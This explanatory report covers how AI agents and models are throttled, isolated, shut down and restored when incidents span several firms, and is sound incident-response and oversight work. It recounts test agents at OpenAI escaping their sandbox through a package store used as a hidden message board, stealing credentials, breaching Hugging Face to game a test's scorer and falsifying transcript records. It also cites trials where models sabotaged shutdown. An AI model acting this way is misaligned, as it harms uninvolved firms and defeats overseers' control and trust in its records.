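# Stopping, Isolating and Restoring AI Systems in Incidents That Span Several Organisations

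## Who runs a deployed AI system and where it can be stopped

Stopping an AI system means deliberately interrupting all or part of it while it runs. Refineries and chemical plants have long used safety systems that halt a process when conditions become hazardous. American policymakers have recently proposed comparable "kill switches" for AI, as Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji note in *AI Kill Switches* (2026), a briefing from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University. Unlike a refinery, which usually has one operator, an AI system used in a business usually has several. Oren Perez's *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study from Bar-Ilan University, opens with two stops from 2026. In June, a US order against foreign users led the AI company Anthropic to withdraw its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 from all users. In July, Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other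 developers, stopped an intrusion by OpenAI's agents before it knew whose agents they were.

An AI model is a trained program that turns an input, usually text, into an output. Running the model to produce outputs is called inference. The firm that trained the model, the model provider, normally sells access to it over the internet. A firm that uses the model in its own product or operations is a deployer. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps and acts through tools such as code, browsers and accounts. Besides the model, it needs an agent program, which calls the model, carries out the model's instructions and keeps the task going.

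### The firms behind one purchase order

Retailers have begun to use AI to work out what to order and to make deals with suppliers, according to Modern Retail's *AI is now doing parts of merchants' jobs, managing products and vendors* (2026). Pactum, which sells negotiation agents, claims on its website that Walmart has used its bots to extend payment terms with thousands of suppliers. Walmart describes agents that help anticipate demand and keep orders moving through its supply chain. Both companies are describing their own products and operations, so their statements are better evidence that such agents exist than that they work well.

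A smaller, invented case is easier to follow. A chain of homeware shops has an agent that reorders kettles when stock runs low.

1. A timer starts the agent program on a server that the retailer rents from a cloud host. The program sends the model provider a text with the task, the stock figures and a list of available tools.
2. The model provider's servers run inference and return more text, including a request to look up prices at three wholesalers.
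3. The agent program checks this request against the retailer's rules and carries it out with a credential, meaning a password, key or token that lets a program act on another system.
4. The prices come back from the wholesalers' systems. The program passes them to the model, whose next output is a request to order 500 kettles.
5. The program submits the order through a wholesaler's portal, instructs a payments firm to send a deposit, and enters the order in a stock database that yet another software supplier hosts.

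*Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes much the same exchange in general terms. The model's text and tool instructions come back to the agent program for approval, and each tool has its own access controls. The paper makes the agent program responsible for rejecting false tool results and fixing any problems involving third parties, and the end user ultimately responsible for using the chain at all. In the kettle case, both duties would fall to the retailer. This allocation is one author's view, and a retailer that bought the agent ready-made might well dispute it.

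Control of a deployed AI system is divided differently from responsibility for it. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the cloud provider, which hosts the agent's environment, from the model provider, which controls the model. Tool suppliers control their own services, and the application's owner supplies its code and inputs. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and others now sell platforms that run agents for their customers, so a retailer may never manage the server its own agent runs on.

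The number of firms involved can grow or shrink. A retailer that buys its agent from a vendor adds a company to the supply chain, and *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) allows for several deployers working in sequence or in parallel. The number shrinks when one company fills several roles. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain*, Cen, Gailmard and colleagues (2026) started from 36 model providers, collected more than 13,000 public documents and extracted relationships among about 9,700 organisations. Many of these hold several positions at once, such as a cloud provider that also trains models and distributes applications. The map omits private deals and is densest around the large model providers. If the homeware chain took its model, server and agent platform from one such company, it would have fewer companies to contact in an emergency, but a broad stop would also affect that company's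 many other customers.

Knowledge, like control, is split among the organisations. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) argues that model providers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only once a model is part of a particular agent with particular tools. In the example, the model provider receives text about kettles and cannot tell whether 500 is a sensible number. The wholesaler receives a valid order from a known customer. Only the retailer can compare the order with last year's sales, and it may not do so until the invoice arrives.

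### Throttling, isolation, shutdown and restoration

Suppose the wholesaler starts selling kettles in cases of twelve, but the agent program keeps ordering as if they were sold singly. An order meant for 500 kettles is now an order for 6,000, and the same thing is happening with toasters.

The retailer could throttle the agent. Throttling limits how much or how fast a system can act, or which capabilities it offers, while it keeps running. For example, the retailer could cap the agent at two orders a day, or let it compare prices but not buy. The model provider could also throttle the agent by answering fewer of its requests per minute, but this would slow good orders as well as bad ones.

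Isolation cuts a system off from networks, tools, credentials or other systems. To isolate the kettle agent, the retailer would revoke the credentials for the wholesalers' portals, and the program would keep running but be unable to place orders. Shutdown stops the system entirely. For the kettle agent, that means ending the program and removing the timer that would otherwise restart it the next morning.

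The shops still need kettles during any of these measures, so the purchasing staff go back to placing orders by hand. A fallback is a manual procedure, simpler system or older model that takes over during a stop. Restoration is the staged return to service, including the checks that precede it. Staff would correct the unit, compare every open order with the wholesalers' records, run the agent for a while with a person approving each purchase, and only then lift the cap.

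### Six stopping sites

A stopping site is a place where someone can interrupt a running system. Perez lists six and names the party that typically controls each.

| Stopping site | Who typically controls it | What a stop there achieves | What carries on |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Model provider | Generation of new output ends | Other systems may still carry out instructions already issued |
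| The interfaces to tools and services | Deployer | The agent program loses access to a tool | The program may retry, use another tool or take another route |
| The agent program's server | Deployer or cloud host | The program stops running there | The program can start again elsewhere, and the model still serves other callers |
| The model's servers | Model provider | The model answers no more requests | The program keeps running, with tool calls already issued |
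| The processors | Chip maker or regulator | The operator cannot obtain processors | Existing processors keep working, since export controls govern acquisition and not operation |
| The power supply | Utility or data centre | The local equipment stops | Effects elsewhere remain, and the cut may corrupt the logs |

Every stop listed in the table leaves something running. If the model provider cuts off the retailer just after step 4, the agent program already has the request for 500 cases and can submit it without further output from the model. If the retailer removes the program's access to one wholesaler's portal, the program may try another wholesaler, because its task is to find a supplier.

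The table's column on control needs some qualification. Either party can cut the connection between a program and a tool, so the wholesaler can refuse the retailer's credential and the retailer can withdraw it. A model provider may rent its servers from a cloud company, which then also has some control over them. If the provider has published a model for download, the deployer may run it on its own machines. The entry for processors is the weakest, because the means of stopping them in operation are still largely proposals. Some researchers have suggested chips that would stop by default unless the manufacturer or a regulator kept renewing an authorisation.

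Perez says that his list is incomplete. The July intrusion exposed another possible place to intervene, the channel through which the agents passed messages to one another. Feldgoise and colleagues add the network, where an operator can block one address or disconnect many. Their main concern is how widely an intervention's effects spread. Disconnecting one chip and disconnecting a data centre are both interventions in infrastructure, but the second also stops everyone else's work in the building. They suggest that before ordering a stop, an official should know where the incident originates, which intervention would halt it with the least disruption, who has technical control of that intervention and how to reach them, and how to verify that it worked. In the kettle case, the retailer need only revoke a few credentials. Withdrawing the model from every customer would also stop new instructions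 for kettles, but the disruption would be grossly disproportionate.

Telling the agent to stop is not among the sites because a text instruction is one more input to the model, which may not follow it or may follow one from the wrong person. Perez cites more than 100,000 trials by Schlatter and colleagues on thirteen models. Some of the models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism in up to 97% of runs to finish a task, even when explicitly instructed to allow shutdown. The trials were artificial, and resistance to shutdown appeared at a rate of only about 16% in a test built from ordinary, benign situations. Perez also reports that one agent shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. A model cannot send an email or place an order by itself. It produces a request, and a program with access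 to an account executes it. That program is conventional software, and revoking its credentials works whatever text the model produces.

### What a stop leaves behind

Stopping the agent at any of the six sites does not reverse what it has already done. The wholesaler has the deposit and the order for 6,000 kettles, and warehouse staff may already be loading them onto lorries. An email agreeing a price has reached its recipient. Perez also counts changed records, even those in the deployer's own systems, among the effects that a stop does not reverse. The stock database will show 500 kettles on the way until somebody corrects it, and other software may be using that figure to set prices.

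Undoing what the system did is therefore separate work from stopping it, and often falls to different people. Someone has to cancel the order, ask for the money back, write to the supplier and restore the database from a copy. Some of this depends on the goodwill of firms that did nothing wrong, and some of it will fail. Perez describes an agent that sells off an investment portfolio faster than its owner can read the confirmations. Unwinding those trades is slow, costly and incomplete, even if the owner then halts the agent quickly.

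Perez proposes setting up delays in advance, so that there is time to stop an action before it becomes final. For example, a bank could hold a transfer before settlement, deleted files could stay recoverable, and a message could wait for release. The retailer could hold every order above a certain value for an hour. Because delay has drawbacks, he would limit such rules to actions whose potential harm justifies the wait, and make exceptions where waiting is dangerous. He would also keep copies of essential records where the agent cannot access them.

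Stopping a system in the middle of a task can cause new damage. Perez compares this to shutting down a chemical plant, where the running process keeps heat and pressure under control and an abrupt stop can cause the release that the operators feared. American workplace law accordingly provides for a court-ordered halt to proceed "in a safe and orderly manner". An AI agent stopped abruptly can leave transactions unfinished. If the retailer stops the program after the deposit has gone out but before the order reaches the database, the records show no kettles on order, so a buyer orders another batch. If the program has cancelled one supplier's delivery but not yet booked the replacement, the shelves go empty.

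One remedy is to let the program finish its current transaction and start no new ones, which is sound unless the current transaction is the harmful one. The European Union's AI Act requires that a person be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", but Perez points out that it does not define such a state. For an agent, what counts as safe would depend on which site someone stopped and what they preserved there.

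### Four questions for any arrangement

Perez argues that a working stop needs answers to four questions: what can be stopped, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts in the decision. All four are settled for an escalator. A red button stops the stairs, anyone present may press it, the hazard is in plain view, and recognising it takes no expertise. Yet in February 2026, riders at a station near Boston passed a man caught in an escalator for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped it, and the man later died.

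The table's column of things that carry on shows the limits of what can be stopped with the kettle agent. Who may stop it depends on contracts and job descriptions as much as on technology. A night-shift warehouse manager may see the lorries arriving but have no authority over the purchasing software. The cloud host could freeze the server in seconds but has no obvious right to do so at a stranger's request. Perez argues that no single party can stop an agentic system entirely. That seems too strong for a simple deployment like this one, where the retailer can end the program and revoke its credentials without help, and only actions already under way would continue. The claim fits better where a vendor runs the program, or where copies are running on servers that nobody has listed.

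A trigger is evidence that justifies a stop. A single order for twelve times the usual quantity would be enough, but agents often go wrong gradually, through a series of steps that each look sensible, and then no single step is enough. Whether anyone listens to the warehouse manager depends on whose knowledge counts. In the arrangements that Perez surveys, the law relies mostly on what the regulated firm itself knows, and there is no equivalent of the bystander who could press the escalator's stop button.

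Perez had two language models from different laboratories code about 1,400 incidents from a public database of AI harms, and kept 1,213 for analysis. In about 80% of these, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, cases of informational, economic and societal harm mostly lacked someone with the legal authority to act, while cases involving physical harm or agentic systems mostly lacked the technical means. These proportions deserve some caution because the models worked from published reports, and an incident that somebody halts early is less likely to be reported.

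## Noticing the incident and tracing it to its source

Before anyone can choose a stopping site, someone has to notice that something is wrong. When several firms are involved, someone also has to work out that the odd events each firm has seen are part of one incident, and whose system caused it. With the kettle agent, one wholesaler might notice a huge order for kettles, another a huge order for toasters, and the payments firm an unusual run of deposits. Each can refuse its own transaction, but none has much reason to contact the others. The retailer's name on an order does not show whether a human buyer, an agent or a thief with the retailer's password placed it.

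The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 shows how long this work can take. OpenAI was testing its own agents internally, and for eleven days it did not know that they had got out. It had trained the model, ran the agent program and controlled the test environment, so it could have stopped the agents at most of the sites in the table above without asking anyone.

### Early signals at OpenAI

In its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI traces the trouble to Artifactory, a program from the software company JFrog that stores software packages. OpenAI ran a copy so that agents could install packages without direct access to the internet. On 8 May, an agent in a training run received a spreadsheet task that linked to files on Google Drive, which it could not reach. It tried to reach them through Artifactory and failed, but wrote a file there in the process. On 12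 May, another agent that was missing a file left a note in Artifactory asking for a copy. Other agents found such notes and added their own, using the package store as a message board. By 26 May, agents were using a flaw in Artifactory to reach the internet.

Around that date, a team at OpenAI saw an agent using the message board and instances of disallowed internet access. Agents also left traces at Hugging Face that day. They used credentials that Hugging Face users had accidentally made public to create a repository on the company's platform and set up relays there for their web traffic. OpenAI has found no connection between this activity and the July attack.

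The next signal came on 27 June, when a security tool reported a port sweep, in which a program tests many network connections to see which are open. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, a test of whether models can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. They also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages and move through the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The alert may have seemed tolerable because a hacking test triggers alerts like this even when it is working properly.

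Late on 4 July, the agents' traffic caused an Artifactory outage. Investigators found an unauthorised user account and signs that agents had gained administrator powers. They took Artifactory offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. On 6 July, OpenAI put a rebuilt copy into service and reported the flaw to JFrog, and the cyber tests resumed the next day. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet know about the message board or understand why communication between agents mattered. The June responders had seen both the board and the network activity, so part of the failure was that their finding did not reach these leaders.

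### The attack, 8 to 13 July

OpenAI's table of events gives the following sequence, with times in UTC.

- 8 July: Just after midnight, agents reach the internet through the rebuilt Artifactory. That afternoon they start a new message board.
- 9 July: Agents take over a sandbox, an isolated place for running code, belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal. It gives them a base outside OpenAI. They also find a leaked credential for a storage platform, which OpenAI calls Organization 1, and begin keeping files in that user's account.
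- 10 July: An agent finds 14 Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posts them on the message board.
- 11 July: At 04:38, a specially prepared dataset causes a Hugging Face server to return confidential settings, including credentials. At 16:07, agents run their first command on one of Hugging Face's production systems. By about midnight they can inspect a whole cluster, a group of machines that the company manages together.
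- 12 July: Agents spread to other clusters, copy private data and collect credentials for databases, cloud accounts and the company's messaging platform.
- 13 July: Agents download private source code and submit a change to one of the code repositories, which never reaches production.

The agents were trying to pass ExploitGym. Of its 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and some of these may be impossible. OpenAI describes agents searching online for solutions. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, conclude that the agents mainly sought clues about how the automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and the third is chief scientist at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. On either account, the motive would have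 been hard for Hugging Face to guess, because a security team that considers who stands to gain would suspect a thief, a competitor or a foreign government before an AI agent trying to pass a test.

The three investigations counted different things. Hugging Face counted the agents' actions. Its technical timeline of 27 July, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 of them between 9 and 13 July. The company recovered these from the agents' logs on an outside sandbox and matched them to its own records. OpenAI counted the affected systems and found that agents had run code on 41 of the production workers that process datasets, gained full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories. Wijk and colleagues counted agents and found that, of the tens of thousands OpenAI launched, roughly 1,200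 used the message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Some 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI also sells to the public.

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days, without payment, on records that OpenAI supplied. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts, agents had falsified entries so that the record showed one command while another ran. The falsifications the team found were small tests, but the team could not rule out subtler ones. They also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, and it made errors that they did not catch for some time. Their work did not cover OpenAI's own detection and response, so the account of what its staff noticed, and when, comes only from OpenAI.

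### Containment first, attribution later

Hugging Face knew none of this when it found the intruder. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company uses language models to sort security alerts, and a correlation among several alerts revealed the attack. The intruder had moved through its clusters over a weekend. On Thursday 16 July, the company wrote that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week", which suggests Monday 13 July or shortly after. It has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

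Hugging Face closed the flaws that had let the intruder in, rebuilt the affected machines and revoked the stolen credentials. It could do all this without identifying the model behind the intrusion. It could tell from the pattern of activity that the intruder was an autonomous agent system, but not which model the system used. Its disclosure left open whether this was a commercial model with its safeguards defeated or one that anybody could download.

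Containment by the victim does not stop an attack at its source, though in this case the attack was already fading. Wijk and colleagues found that by the morning of 12 July, activity against Hugging Face had dropped and many agent runs had ended, including those of all the main coordinators they identified. Hugging Face's measures removed the intruder's remaining access but probably do not explain the whole decline.

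To reconstruct the intrusion, Hugging Face first submitted the attack logs to commercial AI models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The company switched to GLM-5.2, a model it could download and run on its own machines, and says it finished in hours an analysis that would usually take days. Running the analysis in-house also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from reaching another company. Hugging Face advises other firms to have such a model ready before an incident.

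OpenAI reports that it read the disclosure and contacted Hugging Face on 17 July. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, dates the contact to 16 July. OpenAI asked, as a customer, whether the intruder had accessed its data. The two firms were therefore in touch within a day or so of the disclosure, but neither realised that OpenAI's own agents had carried out the attack.

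On 19 July at 12:03, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity involving Artifactory's access rights. Between then and 17:37, when responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs, agents read 956 secrets, such as passwords and keys, from a store in OpenAI's cloud and took full control of the machine running one of its Artifactory servers. OpenAI still saw no link to Hugging Face.

On 20 July, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files they had preserved from the Organization 1 account. They discovered the link between the two incidents when they asked Hugging Face to revoke the credentials. Hugging Face said that it had already revoked two of them in response to its own intrusion, and that its investigation had also turned up the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server. OpenAI told the public on 21 July. By 23 July,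 it reported having shut down all work involving that family of research models, but six days later it found and shut down one more version.

### Where the time went

The published dates and times allow a rough calculation of the delays.

| From | To | Delay | What might have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI team sees disallowed internet access, about 26 May | Hugging Face's server first returns credentials, 11 July | About 46 days | Escalation within OpenAI |
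| Port-sweep alert, 27 June | The same event, 11 July | 14 days | A rule to pause a test until staff can explain the alert |
| Hugging Face's server first returns credentials, 11 July, 04:38 | Last action that Hugging Face recovered, 13 July, 14:14 | About 58 hours | Faster weekend alerts at Hugging Face |
| Hugging Face's disclosure, 16 July | The two firms match their evidence, 20 July | 4 days | An exchange of hostnames, account names and stolen credentials |
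| OpenAI's alert, 19 July, 12:03 | OpenAI starts stopping the tests, 17:37 | 5 hours 34 minutes | A ready means of halting every run of one test |

The two longest delays occurred inside OpenAI, where a contact at another company could have done little. OpenAI has since expanded software that checks the models' reasoning and actions for signs of misconduct, and aims to notify staff within 30 minutes. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are to pause the activity. The default for such alerts is now to pause, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw sufficient reason to stop it. OpenAI claims that the software would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach, but it made this estimate after it knew what to look for.

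A shared contact point could have shortened the four days between disclosure and attribution, but only with a better question than the one OpenAI asked on 17 July. If Hugging Face had sent its customers or other AI firms a list of the hostnames and accounts it had found, OpenAI could have searched for them and recognised its own server. OpenAI does not say when Hugging Face first saw the hostname, so this might have saved three days or much less. The list would have come too late to protect Hugging Face, but perhaps early enough to spare OpenAI the break-in of 19 July. Contact networks and reporting deadlines, which a later section covers, would have to address the risk that such a list exposes the victim's weaknesses or implicates an innocent firm.

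If either company had recognised the relays of 26 May on Hugging Face's platform as the work of OpenAI's agents, the two could have been talking more than six weeks before the attack. A contact point would have helped only after someone had noticed the relays.

### What an agent identifier would record

*IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposed labelling AI agents so that tracing them would depend less on luck. Without such labels, an investigator may not know whom to investigate, or a victim whom to ask for a shutdown. Each ID would have a unique string that refers to a single instance of an AI system, roughly one user's session with it, and would contain or link to information about that instance. The paper suggests that a basic version include the system's documentation, a database of its past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or were created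 by it. The ID could also name the firm running the instance.

The agent would send its ID with each request, much as an aircraft carries a tail number that can be used to look up its maintenance history. The service receiving the request could read the ID and later pass it to an auditor or regulator. In one example, an agent malfunctions and floods search engines and discussion forums. Each service blocks it and reports the ID to the firm that runs it. Because the complaints share an ID, the firm can tell that they concern one problem and which session to stop. Without the ID, each service could still revoke the agent's key or block its internet address, but the next service would get no warning. In the kettle case, complaints from two wholesalers and a payments firm would point to the same agent.

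An agent's ID helps investigators after an incident only if someone logged it with the agent's actions. Chan and colleagues imagine a scam in which one agent creates many others to make phone calls. The telephone company stores each caller's ID with the record of the call. Police follow the links from these agents back to the original one, and may need a warrant for the logs of the firms that ran them. The shared ID lets them match records held by different companies. The police could also trace internet addresses, and Chan and colleagues concede that the ID might only save time in this case. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) points out that an address may not identify a particular agent. It compares agent IDs to the process numbers that let an operating system monitor or restrict one program among many.

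*Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (2022), an older proposal, would also number the incident. Its code combines the issuing authority, an incident number and a variant number, so that separate databases could refer to the same event. This would keep later reports together, but OpenAI and Hugging Face could not have shared a code before 20 July, because someone must know that both cases are part of the same incident before assigning one.

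### Stolen accounts and unregistered agents

A service that receives an ID needs to know that nobody altered it on the way, that the named issuer issued it, and that it belongs to the agent presenting it. Chan and colleagues think existing technology could largely provide these assurances. Encrypted connections protect against alteration, and a digital signature shows who issued the ID. Other standards can bind the ID to a particular output, so that an attacker cannot simply copy it onto another agent's work. Chan and colleagues leave aside whether the issuer deserves trust and whether its information is accurate.

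Much of this would have failed in the Hugging Face attack. The agents used the credentials of Hugging Face's users, stored files in a stranger's account and ran code in a Modal customer's sandbox. IDs tied to those accounts would have led investigators to people who had, at most, left a password or a service exposed. Chan and colleagues foresee such false accusations and warn against treating an ID as sole or conclusive evidence.

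Unregistered agents are the other gap. OpenAI did not intend its test agents to use outside services, so it would have had little reason to give them IDs for doing so. People who run agents on their own machines also have no provider to issue IDs. Chan and colleagues suggest an automated service for these users, modelled on Let's Encrypt, which issues security certificates to websites. Companies could then slow down or restrict agents that present no ID, but they would first have to recognise them as agents, and an agent that uses a person's account can pass for that person. Chan and colleagues consider the tests that websites use to tell humans from machines only an interim solution.

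IDs therefore suit agents whose owners want others to recognise them. The homeware chain, for example, would probably welcome a call from a wholesaler about a strange order. When an agent has escaped its owner's controls, investigators still depend on the traces it leaves, which in July were a hostname, a storage account and some stolen credentials.

### Privacy

An ID that an agent keeps across services can also be used to track its user. Even a random string can identify someone if records show when the agent was active and what it did. Companies could combine these records into a profile of the user, as advertisers do with cookies. Chan and colleagues also expect pressure to add more information once IDs exist, some of which could lead services to turn people away unfairly. The table that links IDs to user accounts would attract thieves, and a government could demand it. *Infrastructure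 for AI Agents* adds that attackers could use IDs to single out particular agents and the people behind them.

Chan and colleagues respond by proposing limits on what IDs disclose and when they are required. An ID could show a service only the information the service needs, and reveal the user's identity only to the authorities. They would focus any ID requirement on agents that make large payments or contact people, and still let agents without IDs use services. They acknowledge that it is difficult to stop a company from passing on personal information it has received.

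An ID for incident response could work with very little personal information. The wholesaler needs a string to quote and the name of a firm to call, and only that firm needs to know whose session it was. This keeps the user's name out of the wholesaler's records, though the firm's own record of users and sessions could still be stolen or legally demanded. In the Hugging Face incident, the missing name was that of a company testing its own models, and responders could have found it without any user's name.

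## Choosing between throttling, suspension and shutdown

OpenAI's on-call staff let the hacking test continue after the alert of 27 June. A model provider that is unsure about an alert usually has milder options than a full stop. It can slow down or block individual customers, withdraw a single tool, or answer with a weaker model while its staff investigate.

O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023), in *Deployment Corrections*, gave an early list of such measures, drawing on how cybersecurity teams respond to intrusions. The five groups are restrictions on particular users, limits on how often anyone can use the model, restrictions on its capabilities or features, restrictions on what people use it for, and shutdown. A provider can combine them, for example by letting outside auditors keep the full model while other customers lose the ability to fine-tune it (train it further for their own tasks).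 The list applies only where the provider controls access to the model, because nobody can enforce a limit on a downloaded copy. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) repeats the list and adds that a provider needs continuous logs and agreed thresholds for applying each measure.

Many of the controls for limiting an AI system are now routine. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) reviewed what Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock had documented as of May 2026, and found rate limits, output filters and tool permissions at all four. Ansari rates 13 of 20 monitoring, verification and enforcement measures as adequate against a user with few resources, but only three as adequate against a user with the resources of an intelligence service, though these ratings are one author's judgement.

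### From rate limits to full shutdown

A rate limit caps the number of requests, or the amount of text, that a customer can send to a model in a minute. Providers already use such limits for billing and for allocating capacity, so they can tighten one by changing a setting, and the change can affect a customer's next request. According to Ansari, Anthropic's standard limits ranged from 50 requests a minute in the lowest tier to 4,000 in the highest, so moving a customer from the top tier to the bottom would cut its maximum by almost 99%. But a rate limit does little to prevent harm that takes only a few requests, and it is less effective if a user spreads the work over many accounts. It mostly affects customers with heavy legitimate traffic, while a shop that sends three requests an hour may not notice it.

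Blocking an account is just as quick once the provider knows which one to block, and it spares other account holders. But the culprit can return under another name, and the account may belong to a software vendor whose users would all lose the service. *AI Kill Switches* lists blocks on access and on network addresses among the measures against a malicious user of a commercial model. Stopping an agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once. A provider can also cut off everybody except approved customers. In a hypothetical case from O'Brien and colleagues, a company considers this but rejects it because the attackers could break into the approved accounts.

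A provider that cannot identify the culprit may still recognise a pattern in the requests or outputs, and a filter can block harmful outputs before they reach the customer. Ansari found that Amazon sells a filter that customers configure, Google lets customers set thresholds for four kinds of content, Anthropic runs its own filter on its servers, and OpenAI offers a free checking service that customers call themselves. In an emergency, a provider can tighten a filter on its own servers for all customers at once, but an optional checker protects only those who call it. On its security blog, Microsoft recommends lists of blocked inputs for the first hours but advises against relying on them permanently, because adversaries adapt. A filter also does not fix the source of the problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that modify themselves as they work, distinguishes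 blocking an output from repairing the memory, rule or skill that produced it. Without that repair, the agent may later produce the same harmful content in different words that the filter does not recognise.

Disabling a tool makes sense when the harm comes through one channel, such as web browsing or running code. If the provider hosts the tool, it can refuse the next call. If the customer hosts it, as in the kettle case, the provider can only try to keep the model from requesting it, and a firm closer to the tool has to block any requests the model still makes. Either way, customers whose products depend on the tool lose it even if they used it safely. O'Brien and colleagues also suggest shrinking the context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, but warn that this would break every prompt longer than the new limit. Removing a dangerous capability from the model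 requires further training and tests, so it takes too long to help in the first hours. One common training method only steers the model away from dangerous outputs and leaves the capability in place.

### Sending requests to a weaker model

Some providers now pass suspicious requests to a less capable model. A classifier, a program trained to sort text into categories, makes the decision while the user waits. According to OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, requests that look like risky hacking work may go to the older GPT-5.2. If a user's requests repeatedly set off the classifier, OpenAI can send everything from the account to the weaker model until the user obtains clearance or the restriction lapses, according to Vaughan (2026) in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, a personal blog post about OpenAI's coding agent. For some requests to GPT-5.6, OpenAI instead runs extra checks that take longer, and offers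 the user a faster but less capable model if they don't want to wait.

Anthropic's *Fable 5 fallback billing guide* explains that the company released Fable 5 with a fallback to Opus 4.8 on every topic related to biology and cybersecurity. This let it offer the new model sooner for everything else. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* names a later fallback, Opus 5, which has less biological capability and so can give a malicious user less help. Companies that call Fable 5 from their own software have to switch on the fallback or write one; otherwise, a flagged request may halt their product.

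Rerouting acts within a single request and leaves most customers unaffected, but it doesn't prevent harm that the weaker model can also do, or catch harmful requests that the classifier doesn't recognise. It also disrupts people whose legitimate work resembles an attack. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* acknowledges that security professionals may be affected while the company tunes its classifiers, and offers vetted users fewer interruptions. An agent can also trigger a classifier when its user has asked for nothing suspicious. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* says that the checks for Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 cover everything the model reads, including files and search results. In principle, somebody could plant alarming text on a web page to make visiting agents less capable.

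### Withdrawing a version or the whole model

If the trouble began with an update, the provider can return to the previous version. This is quick if the old version is still running on some servers, and slower if the provider must first find room for it and load it. It affects every user of the new version, including those who have adapted their software to it. O'Brien and colleagues propose withdrawing several earlier versions too if the provider cannot tell whether they share the fault. If an agent wrote bad instructions into its memory under the faulty version, the restored version will read them, so *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* recommends rollback records tied to a specific version of the model or its stored context. Microsoft points out that a single clean test proves little, because the same prompt can give a different result another time.

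Suspending a model stops it for everybody, including customers who had nothing to do with the incident, while the provider keeps the model itself. A provider that has prepared can refuse new requests within minutes, but copies outside its control and actions already under way continue. O'Brien and colleagues think that losing access to a model could lead to deaths in some industries. They cite two early suspensions. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for scientific text, after three days because it invented facts. Neither had been available long enough for many other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more when a model has been in use for longer.

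Published procedures are more detailed for single customers than for whole models. Ansari reports that Anthropic's usage policy provides for throttling, suspending and finally terminating a customer's access. OpenAI's documented process for retiring a model includes advance notice and a transition period, which suit a planned replacement but are little help in an emergency.

Full shutdown can mean cutting power to the machines that run the model, deleting the model, or barring its return until an independent review approves it. Cutting power works immediately but also stops any other work on those machines. Deletion is permanent, does not remove stolen copies, and is rarely necessary to stop the harm. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which deals with systems that have escaped human control, requires containment to end the system's freedom to operate but allows the system to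 be kept in a contained state. Keeping the model also lets investigators study it.

In another invented case from O'Brien and colleagues, a partial stop leads to a full one. In the middle of the night, a model begins to give answers unrelated to users' questions. When users mark more than 3% of answers as unsatisfactory, an automatic rule cuts off all but a small group of essential customers. About 15% of that group's requests still get unrelated answers, all about biology. Staff compare these answers with what the customers asked and conclude by 5 a.m. that something is tampering with the requests. The head of the security team then shuts the model down without waking the chief executive. The partial stop let staff study the fault while it was happening, but essential customers kept getting wrong answers for hours.

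### The value of the first half hour

Suppose a software vendor runs a thousand customer-service agents for online shops, all on one provider's model. After a faulty update, each agent emails one shopper's address and order history to another shopper once a minute. Each agent then takes 60 harmful actions an hour, for a total of 60,000.

The provider receives a complaint but is not sure what it means. After 30 minutes it cuts the vendor's requests by 95%, and we assume this cuts the harmful emails by the same proportion. Staff then investigate. Three hours after the complaint, they are certain and refuse all the vendor's requests.

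- In the first half hour, the agents send 30,000 harmful emails.
- In the next two and a half hours, they send 3,000 an hour, or 7,500.
- The total is 37,500.

If the provider had left the agents at full speed until it was certain, they would have sent 180,000. Shutting them down at 30 minutes would have limited the total to 30,000. The throttle therefore prevents 95% of what an immediate shutdown would have prevented, and the provider can use it before it is certain. However, for two and a half hours the vendor can answer only about one shopper in twenty.

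Of the 37,500 emails, 80% went out before the throttle began. Starting the throttle a minute sooner would prevent 950 emails. Tightening it from 95% to 99% would prevent 6,000, about as many as starting six minutes sooner. A provider would do better to impose a rough limit straight away than to spend ten minutes discussing the exact one.

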